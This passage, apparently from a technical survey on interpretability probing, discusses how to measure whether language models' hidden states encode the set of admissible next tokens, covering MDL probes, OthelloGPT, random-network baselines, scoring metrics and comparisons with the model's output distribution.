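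A second argument for simple probes is that they can show the admissible set is encoded in a form convenient for later layers to use, as well as present. If a simple function can read the set from a middle layer, later layers can probably read it too, but they may never do so if extracting it takes a large network.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the choice between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that learned the task. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between label and hidden state, i.e. how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the label. With A for the admissible set and h for the hidden state, any probe gives a lower bound:

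I(A; h) ≥ H(A) − (the probe's average loss in bits)

H(A) is the uncertainty about A before seeing the state. A better probe has a lower loss and gives a tighter bound, so restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse. Another argument against penalising probes for memorising is that knowing a language involves memorising its words.

Their proof also shows that a model's hidden states can't contain more information about the label than the text does, because the model computes them from the text. If different texts always produce different states, the states contain exactly as much information as the text. The prefix determines the admissible set, so we know without running an experiment that any network that gives every prefix its own hidden state has all the information about that set. On the two-pair strings, this is 1.58 bits per position, and a network with random weights has it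 too.

This is a strong argument, but it mainly shows that mutual information is the wrong measure of whether a model represents a constraint, because the trained model has to have computed a constraint to represent it. Pimentel and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a perfect probe teaches us about language and not about the representation, and they recommend that researchers define ease of extraction more carefully. Their experiments also support this view. For Turkish parts of speech, a probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty when it read BERT's states, but only 0.23 bits when it read context-free word vectors. In theory, BERT's states can't leave more uncertainty than the word vectors, yet they did even though the researchers trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They attribute the result to the difficulty of recovering the word from BERT's states with limited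 data.

The argument for strong probes is most convincing when a probe fails to find information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied 72 combinations of model and task. In ten of them, researchers could steer the model towards the right answer by adding a vector to its hidden states, but could not recover the answer by applying the model's own output layer to its middle layers. A nonlinear probe with a control task recovered the answer in five of the ten. An admissibility study that tried only linear probes could wrongly report such information as absent. It makes sense to use a restricted probe to argue that a model represents a constraint, and the best available probe to argue that it doesn't.

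### Measuring the length of a description

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count the cost of learning the task as part of the score. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. In the version that is easier to implement, called the *online code*, she sends the labels in blocks:

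1. She sends the first block without a probe, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels.
2. Both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She uses that probe's probabilities to encode the next block, which costs few bits if it predicts well.
4. They retrain on the larger set and continue until she has sent everything.

The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(block i + 1 | its hidden states)

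where t₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that learns the rule from a few examples gives a short code. One that reaches the same final accuracy by slowly memorising gives a long one. A second version, the *variational code*, charges directly for the probe's weights and removes unnecessary units during training.

Voita and Titov tested this on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's context-free word embedding, and code lengths are in thousands of bits.

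| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags took nearly twice as many bits. Across ten probe sizes at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but description length was always shorter for the real tags. At layer 1, the variational method cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by description length.

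The bracket language shows the appeal of this approach for admissibility. After nine tokens a bracket is always open, so there are two possible sets of admissible next tokens. A probe that guesses the set for each new prefix and then memorizes the answer needs one bit per prefix, or 10,432 bits in total. If the hidden state holds the type of the latest open bracket, the same kind of probe has only two cases to learn and needs two bits.

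A short code shows that the set of admissible next tokens is easy to extract, though the model may not be the reason. Three copied tokens also give a fairly short code on the two-pair strings, because the linear rule for them is simple. Researchers therefore need to compare a probe's code length with those for the token baselines and for an untrained network.

### The Othello board

Work on OthelloGPT supports both sides of the dispute. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer transformer on lists of legal Othello moves, then probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. The target is again the board, not the admissible set. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across layers, as a percentage of squares.

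| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board in the network was not in a simple linear form. The nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer, was almost always right on the network trained on random legal games.

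A year later, Nanda and colleagues recoded the colours as "mine" and "yours". A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, slightly above the 98.7% of a nonlinear probe on the colours. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "yours" and white is to move. Computing colour from ownership and turn therefore requires a nonlinear probe, but a small one is enough.

A researcher using only linear probes in 2022 would have missed the model's representation of the Othello board. A nonlinear probe found it, but its success didn't show how little the probe itself had to compute. For admissible sets, too, recoding the target may be worthwhile after a linear probe fails. If a model stores whether the open bracket matches the last closer, a linear probe will decode that relation but not the bracket's type.

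### What an untrained network controls for

In the Othello study, Li and colleagues trained the same kinds of probe on the trained network and on a random network with the same architecture and input moves. A probe's score on the random network therefore includes whatever it can get from label frequencies and from information about the moves that remains after random mixing. The nonlinear probe had the same capacity on both networks, but its error rate was about 25% on the random network and 1.7% on the trained one, so capacity alone can't explain its success.

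Researchers have to check that the baseline works. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of about 35% for a linear probe on a randomly initialised network, whereas Li and colleagues report error rates equivalent to 71–73% accuracy. Always guessing "empty" would be right for roughly half of the squares, so a properly trained probe should score above 35%. The gap may come from how the probe was trained, and the lower figure makes the trained network look better.

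The result also depends on how much of the network is random. Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's upper layers with random matrices but kept its trained word embeddings. For parts of speech, a probe on the first layer was right 95.7% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the fully trained model. The description lengths differed more, at 294,000 bits for the partly random model and 192,000 for the trained one. If the embeddings had been random too, the gap would also have reflected what the model learned about individual words. Keeping the trained embeddings is the stricter test for admissibility, because the current token alone is a strong predictor of which tokens can come next.

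Comparing a trained network with an untrained one doesn't rule out that training only made past tokens easier to read, without making the model compute the constraint. Attention heads may learn to copy the last few tokens cleanly into each position, while a random network blurs them together. A probe could then parse the copies in the trained network and fail on the random one. In OthelloGPT, the first attention layer does copy in which squares players have used, and this probably explains part of the trained network's advantage. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because working out the colours from a list of moves requires following every capture in order, and that would be hard for a probe with one hidden layer.

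*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests several alternatives to full randomisation. One is to reinitialise a single block of the network, which would test whether that block contributes to the probe's success. Another is to use a partly trained checkpoint. For brackets, the most useful checkpoint would be one that already copies recent tokens but still predicts closing brackets badly. Jiang's networks trained to output nesting depth serve a similar purpose, since they learned to process the same strings for a different task.

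Researchers can also test directly whether a probe could recover earlier tokens from the hidden state and work out the admissible set from them. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) studies networks that infer an unknown quantity from several inputs. It trains one probe to read the inferred probabilities from the hidden layer and an "input probe" to reconstruct the inputs from the same layer. For sequences, it trains an input probe for each time lag. An admissibility study could similarly train a probe for the token at each earlier position. If the admissible set is readable but equally flexible probes can't recover the earlier tokens, the admissibility probe is unlikely to have worked out the set from those tokens. Recovering the tokens wouldn't show that it did, because a hidden state can hold both the tokens and the constraint.

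## Scoring a predicted set of tokens

All the bracket scores so far are exact-set accuracies, so a prediction that gets two of the three admissible tokens right counts the same as one that gets none. Other metrics give partial credit. On the same 32 positions, the current-token baseline scores from 87.5% to 100%, depending on the metric.

### The metrics

Let A be the admissible set at a position, P the set the probe predicts, and M the vocabulary size, including END. Vertical bars denote the size of a set. Each metric gives a score for one position, and researchers usually average the scores over positions.

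- Exact-set accuracy is 1 if P = A and 0 otherwise.
- Per-token accuracy is the share of the M tokens that the probe classifies correctly: 1 − (|P ∪ A| − |P ∩ A|) / M.
- Precision is the share of the predicted tokens that are admissible: |P ∩ A| / |P|.
- Recall is the share of the admissible tokens that the probe predicts: |P ∩ A| / |A|.
- Jaccard overlap penalises both kinds of error at once: |P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|.
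- Average precision uses the probe's ranking of all the tokens. If r(σ) is the rank of token σ and h(σ) is the number of admissible tokens ranked at or above it, the score is (1/|A|) Σ_(σ ∈ A) h(σ)/r(σ).
- Support recovery at k uses only the k highest-ranked tokens, T_k: |T_k ∩ A| / min(k, |A|).

A common choice for k is |A|, the size of the admissible set at that position. Precision, recall and recovery are then all the same number, which researchers in information retrieval call R-precision.

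### Thresholds and set size

A probe usually gives each token a score, so exact-set accuracy, per-token accuracy, precision, recall and Jaccard overlap require a threshold to turn the scores into a set. The threshold should be chosen on the training data or a separate validation set. A probe whose classes are whole sets, which is possible in the bracket language, doesn't need a threshold.

Average precision and recovery are more lenient because they depend only on the ranking. Suppose that at one position every admissible token scores at least 0.4 and every other token at most 0.3, while at another position the admissible tokens score at least 0.8 and the others at most 0.6. The ranking is perfect at both positions, but no single threshold gives the right set at both.

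Setting k = |A| also gives the probe the size of the set. This adds no information in the bracket language, where every set has three members, but in JSON the size can reveal almost everything about the set. Only a colon or white space may follow a field name, whereas nearly any token may appear inside a quoted string. The task is harder if the probe must also predict where the list ends. Average precision has the same weakness, though less obviously, because it reaches 100% exactly when recovery at |A| does, which is when every admissible token ranks above every inadmissible one.

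A fixed k doesn't give the probe the size of the admissible set, but it has other problems. If k is smaller than the set, the probe can get a perfect score by listing only the easiest tokens. If k is larger, wrong tokens at the end of the list don't lower the score. It therefore makes sense to report scores for several values of k. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) does this for a different target, the words that a model can recover from text split into characters. Across six values of k from 1 to 20, the scores rose with k, but the pattern across layers stayed much the same.

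Recovery can be less regular for admissible sets. On the two-pair bracket strings, a constant ranking that puts the openers first and END third has a recovery of 100% at k = 1 and k = 2, 79.2% at k = 3, and 89.6% at k = 4. Only k = 3 matches the size of the set.

### The bracket baselines on every metric

The current-token baseline gets four positions wrong, each directly after an inner pair closes. At these positions it correctly predicts the two openers but predicts END instead of a closer, so it gets partial credit on every metric except exact-set accuracy.

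The table compares it with the constant guess "both openers and END". For the ranking metrics, the two closers are tied for last place, and average precision is the mean over their two possible orders.

| Metric | Constant guess | Current token | Current token, after an inner pair closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-set accuracy | 37.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Per-token accuracy | 75.0% | 95.0% | 60.0% |
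| Precision and recall | 79.2% | 95.8% | 66.7% |
| Jaccard overlap | 68.75% | 93.75% | 50.0% |
| Average precision | 93.2% | 98.6% | 89.2% |
| Recovery at 3 | 79.2% | 95.8% | 66.7% |
| Recovery at 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Partial credit can be misleading. In the last column, a baseline that gets every one of these sets wrong still has an average precision of 89.2%. The two openers are always admissible, so any predictor that lists them gets two thirds of every set right without using the string. Leaving the openers out of the score removes this advantage. Exactly one of the remaining three tokens is admissible at each position, so the Jaccard overlap of the current-token baseline drops to its exact-set accuracy, 87.5%.

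Easy positions raise the average, as easy tokens do, so researchers should also split results by whether the recent tokens determine the set. After an opener, they always do. After a closer, the researcher can report the 12 positions where nothing is open separately from the four where a bracket is still open. Reporting only the four hard positions would hide errors on the others, because a predictor that always answered ")" after a closer would get half of the four right and all of the other 12 wrong.

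In real text, a researcher can call a position settled if the last n tokens had the same admissible set every time they occurred in the training data. Sequences of n tokens that never occurred there need a separate group.

### Base rates for each token

Per-token accuracy is almost useless with a large vocabulary. Suppose 20 of 50,000 tokens are admissible at some position. A probe that predicts no tokens has a per-token accuracy of 99.96%. A probe that finds all 20 but adds 180 wrong ones has a lower accuracy, 99.64%, even though it has narrowed 50,000 candidates down to 200. Jaccard overlap ranks them more sensibly, with 0% for the first probe and 10% for the second.

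Exact-set accuracy can be low even when a probe classifies nearly every token correctly. If a probe classified each of the 50,000 tokens correctly with a probability of 99.99%, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole set right at only 0.7% of positions. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since many tokens are admissible in exactly the same places. A researcher can merge such tokens into one output, so that a single mistake about variable names, for example, doesn't count thousands of times.

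Tokens also differ in how often they are admissible. Let p_σ be the share of positions at which token σ is admissible. A predictor that ignores the hidden state and gives each token its more common status has a per-token accuracy of

(1/M) Σ_σ max(p_σ, 1 − p_σ)

On the two-pair strings, p is 1 for each opener, 10/32 for each closer and 12/32 for END, so this predictor scores 80%. A cruder baseline pools all the tokens and calls everything admissible. It scores 60%, because 96 of the 160 combinations of position and token are admissible. The current-token baseline's 95% is 35 points above the cruder baseline but only 15 points above the predictor that uses a separate p for each token.

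The predictor that scores 80% always outputs only the two openers. It is never exactly right, but on this metric it beats the constant guess with END, which scores 75% per token. The best constant guess therefore depends on the metric, and researchers need to find it separately for each metric they report.

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) shows how much this can change a conclusion. For a study of language models and banned ingredients, Agarwal trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which of five ingredients the model would leave out of a recipe it had not yet written. The probes predicted the model's later behaviour rather than an admissible set, but both targets have one yes-or-no label per item. Agarwal trained the probes on 900 dishes and tested them on 100 others.

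| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled majority, the same answer for every ingredient | 65.0% |
| The more common answer for each ingredient | 77.4% |
| Linear probe, layer 24 | 81.6% |
| Nonlinear probe, layer 24 | 83.8% |

The best of eight combinations of layer and probe beat the pooled baseline by 18.8 points and the base rates by 6.4. The base rates varied widely by ingredient, with the model leaving out garlic for 19% of dishes and heavy cream for 94%. At layer 8, both probes beat the pooled baseline by more than 12 points but matched the base-rate accuracy exactly on all five ingredients, so they had decoded nothing useful about the particular dish.

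Nearly all of the gain at layer 24 came from soy sauce and sugar, which improved by 14 and 16 points. The other three ingredients stayed within one point of their base rates. Agarwal adds that even the gain for soy sauce and sugar may reflect only which dishes normally contain which ingredients.

An average over tokens would hide this pattern, so it helps to report tokens or groups of tokens separately. A useful score for each token is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy where the token is admissible and the accuracy where it isn't. Any constant guess scores 50%. On the bracket strings, the current-token baseline scores 90% on each closer and on END. The openers have no score because they are admissible at every position.

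### Sets of very different sizes

A predictor does better by chance when the admissible set is larger. One that ranks the tokens at random has an expected recovery at |A| of |A|/M. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 0.04% for a set of 20 tokens and 80% for a set of 40,000. A model of JSON could therefore have a higher average than a model of chess simply because JSON contains many positions inside quoted strings, where most tokens are admissible.

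Recall also depends on how the researcher averages it. Suppose that half of the positions admit the same 40,000 tokens and the other half admit only one token, which is not among the 40,000. A probe that always predicts those 40,000 tokens has a recall of 100% where they are admissible and 0% elsewhere, so its average recall over positions is 50%. If the researcher instead pools the admissible tokens from all positions before dividing, recall is 99.998%.

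Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, correct for set size when they compare small transformers trained on variants of Othello. They score the model's own next-move probabilities, with no probe involved:

α = 1 − KL(p ‖ q) / KL(p ‖ u)

Here p is the true distribution over next moves, q is the model's distribution, and u gives equal probability to every move in the game, legal or not. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode moves drawn from p with a code designed for q or u. A perfect model scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0.

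Dividing by KL(p ‖ u) corrects for the number of legal moves. When all the legal moves are equally likely, KL(p ‖ u) is log₂(65/|A|), where |A| is the number of legal moves and 65 is the number of possible moves, including a pass. A uniform guess over all 65 moves is 4.0 bits worse than the truth if four moves are legal, but only 2.0 bits worse if 16 are. Without the correction, the same guess would look better in games with more legal moves.

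Across twelve combinations of model and game, the average α was between 0.983 and 0.997. A model can score this high and still sometimes favour illegal moves. At a position with ten legal moves, for example, a model would have an α of 0.983 if it gave 3.1% of its probability to illegal moves and spread the rest evenly over the legal ones. α can also be negative. It fell to −2.9 when Chawla and colleagues scored predictions for ordinary Othello against a version with scrambled move names.

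A similar correction works for accuracy. Altabaa and colleagues use (a − b)/(1 − b) for several of their tasks, where a is the accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer. For exact-set accuracy on the two-pair strings, this gives the current-token baseline a score of 80%, because it is 50 points more accurate than the constant answer, out of a possible 62.5. For a probe of admissibility, it is more informative to set b to the accuracy of the current-token baseline, which then scores zero.

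### Every position correct

Researchers who train networks on formal languages often use the strict rule of Gers and colleagues, which counts a string as correct only if every predicted set is right. Bhattamishra and colleagues used it in 2020 and called it relatively stringent. Altabaa and colleagues use it for their bracket tasks and note that a model that passes on every string can also decide whether a string is valid, by checking that each token was admissible when it appeared.

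This rule reveals the current-token baseline's weakness even on short strings. With two pairs, the baseline gets every set right only in the four strings with no nesting, so it gets 50% of strings right, compared with 87.5% of positions. With three pairs, it gets 20% of strings and 80% of positions right. With seven pairs, a baseline that answers END after every closer gets two thirds of the sets right but only one string in 429.

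The disadvantage is that the score depends heavily on length, because one wrong set makes the whole string wrong. Altabaa and colleagues also asked pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with their reasoning switched off, for the admissible set after every prefix. Solving the task at 128 pairs required getting at least 90% of the strings right, and no model did so on any of the bracket languages. But each string of that length requires 257 sets. If errors are independent, a model would need to get 99.96% of the sets right to pass, and one that got 98% of them right would get fewer than 1% of the strings right. A model can therefore score near zero even when most of its sets are correct.

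Whole-string scores also need a baseline, even though guessing might seem hopeless. With a single type of bracket and no depth limit, a predictor can always answer as if the first bracket stays open until the very end. For strings of n pairs, this fixed answer is right for a share of

(n + 1) / (2(2n − 1))

which approaches a quarter as the strings get longer. At 128 pairs and more, the networks that failed scored between 20% and 33%, close to what the fixed answer achieves.

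### A probability cut-off for legal symbols

A researcher can compute exact-set accuracy for the language model itself by choosing a cut-off for next-token probabilities. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, count a position as correct if every symbol that could come next has a probability of at least 0.005 and every other symbol has less. They call this categorical accuracy. They needed a cut-off above zero because conventional networks can't give a symbol a probability of exactly zero.

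They compared conventional recurrent networks with small ones that an evolutionary search had selected for both accuracy and simplicity. On Dyck-2, the best network of each kind had an average loss of 1.19 bits per symbol, against an optimum of 1.18. But categorical accuracy was 89.0% for the conventional network and 99.3% for the evolved one. A small probability on an illegal symbol barely changes the loss, but it counts as an error if it exceeds the cut-off. The two metrics can therefore lead to different conclusions about which network has learned the rule.

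In the caption to their results, Lan and colleagues describe only the second half of the rule, that illegal symbols must have a probability below 0.005. Under that version, a model that gave "(" a probability of 1 at every position would score 100% on the bracket language, because "(" is always legal, but it would score zero under the full rule.

A fixed cut-off also fails for large sets. At most 200 tokens can have a probability of 0.005 or more, since probabilities add up to 1. Even a perfect model of JSON would fail the rule inside a quoted string, where thousands of tokens are admissible. The cut-off would have to be lower there, or depend on the size of the set.

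### When only the top prediction counts

The loosest rule checks only whether the model's most likely next token is legal, which is recovery at 1 applied to the model's own ranking. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this the next-token test and shows that passing it can require little.

In one example, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A model that always gives each column the same probability uses no information about the board. But if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the model's choice is legal in more than 99% of all possible states.

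A stricter metric doesn't solve this problem. If each possible state is counted once, no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷ = 99.3% of states, so always guessing "all seven columns" would also have an exact-set accuracy of 99.3%. Only the rare states with a full column can show whether a model keeps count. Vafa and colleagues prove that, for rules that a finite number of states can describe, a model that allows exactly the legal tokens after every prefix has recovered the whole language, but being right after nearly every prefix doesn't guarantee this.

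They also trained three transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, each on a different kind of route. The turn each model rated most likely was legal 100% of the time, after rounding, compared with 3% for an untrained model. The researchers then took pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination, so exactly the same continuations were legal after both. On a test of whether the models treated the two routes alike, scored from 0 to 1, they scored only 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50.

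The next-token test also ignores legal tokens that the model leaves out. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if the continuation it chooses is always legal. A sound model can therefore never choose most of the legal moves. In their chess experiments, models trained on the larger collections of games chose a legal move in 99.75% to 99.98% of test positions. They then had an opponent pick legal moves that made an illegal reply as likely as possible. Against a model trained on ten million random games to predict the next token, this opponent forced an illegal move in 97.2% of 1,000 games.

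A model trained on 16 million human games did better, making illegal moves in about 38% of games. The figure rose to 86% when each game began with 60 random legal moves. A probe for admissible sets could have the same weakness, so researchers who report a high average on ordinary text should also report a score on deliberately difficult or unusual prefixes.

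## Comparing the probe with the model's own output distribution

To tell whether a probe on a late layer merely copies the model's own next-token scores, we have to compare the probe with the model's output distribution. Token baselines can't detect this copying.

### The output layer is a linear readout

After the last layer, a transformer rescales its hidden state, a step called normalisation, and multiplies the result by a matrix W that has one row for each token. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write this as

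p̂ = softmax(Wh)

where h is the rescaled state and p̂ is the output distribution. The product Wh gives each token a number called its logit. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, so that they become probabilities.

A linear admissibility probe has the same form, with one row of weights for each token. If its rows equal those of W, it ranks the tokens in the same order as the model. Training will push it towards such weights if likely tokens are mostly admissible. The set of tokens it labels admissible may still differ slightly from the set above a probability cutoff, because the probe compares each logit with a fixed threshold, whereas a token's probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens.

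Copying the model's output isn't always a mistake, because the output layer can itself encode the constraint. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* for grammars whose derivation trees (diagrams of how the rules build a sentence) all have the same depth. They set a transformer's weights by hand so that its last hidden layer has a neuron for each combination of word and possible tree shape. The neuron equals 1 if the word may come next under that shape and 0 otherwise. The output layer sums each word's neurons and multiplies the sum by a constant α, so admissible words get a positive logit and all other words get zero.

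In one of their examples, two of the ten words in the vocabulary are admissible after a certain seven-word prefix. If only one tree shape fits the prefix, α = 6 gives the eight inadmissible words a combined probability of 8/(2e⁶ + 8), just under 1%, and a larger α lowers it further.

A linear probe on this last hidden layer could get every set right by copying the output layer, and it would still be reading sets that the network had computed. So a probe that only matches the model's output doesn't count against the constraint, but the output alone would have revealed as much.

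The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Those weights also don't make all admissible words equally likely. A word that fits two tree shapes gets a logit of 2α, so with α = 6 it is about 400 times as likely as a word that fits one. A probability threshold could therefore miss the less likely word, even though the logits separate it cleanly from the inadmissible ones.

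### Two baselines from the output

The *threshold baseline* predicts that a token is admissible if the model gives it a probability above τ, a threshold the researcher chooses on the training positions. Suppose a model has learned the eight bracket strings with two pairs, and its probabilities equal their frequencies.

| Prefix | Model's probabilities | Tokens above the threshold | Admissible set |
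|---|---|---|---|
| "(" | 0.25 for each opener, 0.5 for ")" | both openers and ")" | both openers and ")" |
| "( )" | 0.5 for each opener | both openers | both openers and END |
| "( [" | 1 for "]" | "]" | both openers and "]" |
| "( [ ]" | 1 for ")" | ")" | both openers and ")" |
| "( [ ] )" | 1 for END | END | both openers and END |

With any threshold below 0.25, this baseline predicts the correct set only after the first bracket of each string. Its exact-set accuracy is 25%, below the 37.5% of a constant guess. Every token it predicts is admissible, but the model's training data contained no strings of other lengths, so the model assigns no probability to tokens that would lead to one.

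A linear probe on this model's five output probabilities scores 100%. A probe on its hidden states might also score 100%, but the 75 points it appears to add are already available from the output. The output probe can add three quarters of the openers' probability to that of END, compare the sum with the probability of each closer, and pick the largest. The output therefore determines the admissible set at every position, although the admissible tokens aren't simply the likely ones.

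With a large vocabulary, the full output distribution is too strong a baseline for the last layer. The unembedding matrix W has far more rows than columns, so in general one can solve for the final hidden state h from the list of log-probabilities. A linear probe on that list can then do whatever a linear probe on h can do, and the two will perform equally well whether or not the model computed the constraint. For the last layer, it makes more sense to give the baseline only each token's own log-probability and rank, which tests whether the probe does more than list likely tokens.

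The *early-readout baseline*, also known as the logit lens, applies the model's normalisation and output layer to an earlier hidden state. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, tested it on GPT-2 XL, an older 48-layer model, with 330 English idioms missing their last word. After "every cloud has a silver", the top token was "fish" from layer 6 to 22 and "lining" from layer 23 on. After "pie in the", the correct "sky" didn't become the top token until layer 38. On average, nearly every layer brought the readout closer to the correct word.

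A probe on layer 10 could easily beat this baseline without decoding any constraint, because the probe is trained on layer 10, while W was trained on the last layer's states and may not suit earlier ones. A fairer baseline is a linear map trained on layer 10 to predict the model's final probabilities, followed by a threshold. If the admissibility probe does no better than this map, it may only be predicting the model's output.

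### KL divergence and its direction

Researchers can also measure directly how far the probe's answer is from the model's. Let p be the model's output distribution and q a distribution derived from the probe. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section is then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_σ p(σ) ln(p(σ) / q(σ))

With the natural logarithm, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. An admissibility probe usually gives a yes or no for each token, so its output has to be converted to a distribution before the comparison. The simplest way is to give equal probability to every token the probe classifies as admissible.

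Suppose that exactly three tokens are admissible and that the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Probe's distribution | Predicted set | KL(model ‖ probe) | KL(probe ‖ model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | correct | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | correct | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | one token missing | infinite | 0.16 |

The uniform probe has the set exactly right, yet it diverges from the model by

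0.6 ln(0.6/0.333) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.333) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.333) = 0.20 nats.

This number measures only how unevenly the model spreads its probability over the three tokens. A probe that copies the model's output distribution has zero divergence from it at every position, including those where the model favours an inadmissible token. In Alpay and Senturk's toy case, the model gives the only admissible token a probability of 0.01. A probe that puts all its probability on that token is right, but KL(probe ‖ model) is 4.6 nats and KL(model ‖ probe) is infinite.

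Low divergence shows that a readout agrees with the model, not that it captures the constraint. Brothers and colleagues point out that the early readout has zero divergence at the last layer because there it is the model's output.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. KL(model ‖ probe) weights tokens by the model's probabilities and is infinite if the probe gives zero probability to any token that has nonzero probability under the model. KL(probe ‖ model) weights tokens by the probe's probabilities, so it barely penalises the probe for leaving a token out. In the table, KL(probe ‖ model) is lower for the probe with a missing token (0.16) than for the probe with the correct set (0.24).

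In practice, KL(model ‖ probe) is infinite at every position for any probe that gives zero to the tokens it rejects, because a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. The usual remedy is smoothing, which mixes the probe's distribution with a small share λ of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. But the result depends heavily on λ. With a vocabulary of five tokens, the probe that misses one token has a divergence of 0.35 nats when λ is 0.01 and 0.81 nats when λ is 0.0001. Researchers who report a divergence should also report exact-set accuracy, and should state the direction of the divergence, the smoothing and how they turned the probe's scores into a distribution.

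### Tokens that separate likely from admissible

A probe that copies the model's output distribution and a probe that decodes which tokens are admissible make different predictions only for tokens that are admissible but improbable, or probable but inadmissible.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* gives an example of an inadmissible but probable token, the "are" in "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The verb should agree with "key", but people often make this mistake when a plural noun comes directly before the verb, so "are" may be quite likely there. Admissible but improbable tokens are easy to create in the bracket language, for example by generating training strings in which "[" follows "(" only one time in a thousand.

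Scoring the probe only on tokens that the threshold baseline gets wrong is biased, because the baseline then scores zero by construction and even random guessing beats it. A better test pairs an admissible token with an inadmissible one that has nearly the same model probability after the same prefix, and counts how often the probe ranks the admissible one higher. A probe that only copies the model's output probabilities would score about 50%. The token baselines need to be scored on the same pairs, since the last few tokens of the prefix may be enough to identify the admissible token.

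### Grammaticality and string probability

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* compares a linear probe with the model's average log-probability per token, but on whole sentences rather than next tokens. The probe was trained on 50,000 English sentences and on copies corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. When tested against human judgments in six other languages, it usually separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than log-probability did. With Gemma 2 9B, for example, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for log-probability.

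The regression on hidden states explained 51–73% of the variance in log-probability, yet the probe did not simply reproduce the model's probabilities. Across six models and three English test sets, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and log-probability was only 0.09 to 0.47. Log-probability was also better than the probe at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which is further evidence that the two measures differ.

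The comparison somewhat favors the probe when the sentences differ in content, because rare words lower the log-probability of a grammatical sentence. On Dutch minimal pairs, log-probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models tested, although the probe did better on English and Chinese pairs. Candidate next tokens share their entire prefix, which removes much of log-probability's disadvantage. The model's own probabilities may therefore be harder for a probe to beat in an admissibility experiment.

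### Valid tokens far down the ranking

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models rank valid next tokens above invalid ones. It calls a token valid if at least one valid response continues from it, which is the definition of admissibility. It uses no probe, but its results show how well a threshold baseline could do.

For open-ended requests such as writing a story, no program can list the valid tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore appended each candidate token to the text and had the model complete it greedily, always taking the most likely next token. A second language model graded the grammar, meaning and overall quality of the result from 1 to 10, and the candidate counted as valid if the grades passed a threshold of 9.

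In one story that began with "In", the valid candidates included "Obsidian" at rank 201, "ebriated" at rank 507 (which makes "Inebriated") and "Darth" at rank 35,007. Between them were invalid ones such as "eeded" at rank 208 and "gone" at rank 23,606. On a story-writing task, precision fell quickly as the cut-off moved down the ranking, while recall rose only slowly, even tens of thousands of places down. Larger models did only slightly better.

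Two tasks whose valid sets are known exactly give firmer evidence. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a cut-off that kept the top |A| tokens at each step, where |A| is the true number of valid tokens, so the result depends only on the model's ranking. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, this cut-off recovered the valid tokens perfectly. Ordinary cut-offs did worse because they kept too many or too few tokens. When the models had to write digits with a constrained sum, even the cut-off with the true size made errors, because the models did not reliably rank the valid digits first. For example, if three digits must add up to 5 and the first is 4, the second can only be 0 or 1. A probe that recovered the valid digits where the ranking failed would be doing more than copying the ranking.

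### Labels from the model's own continuations

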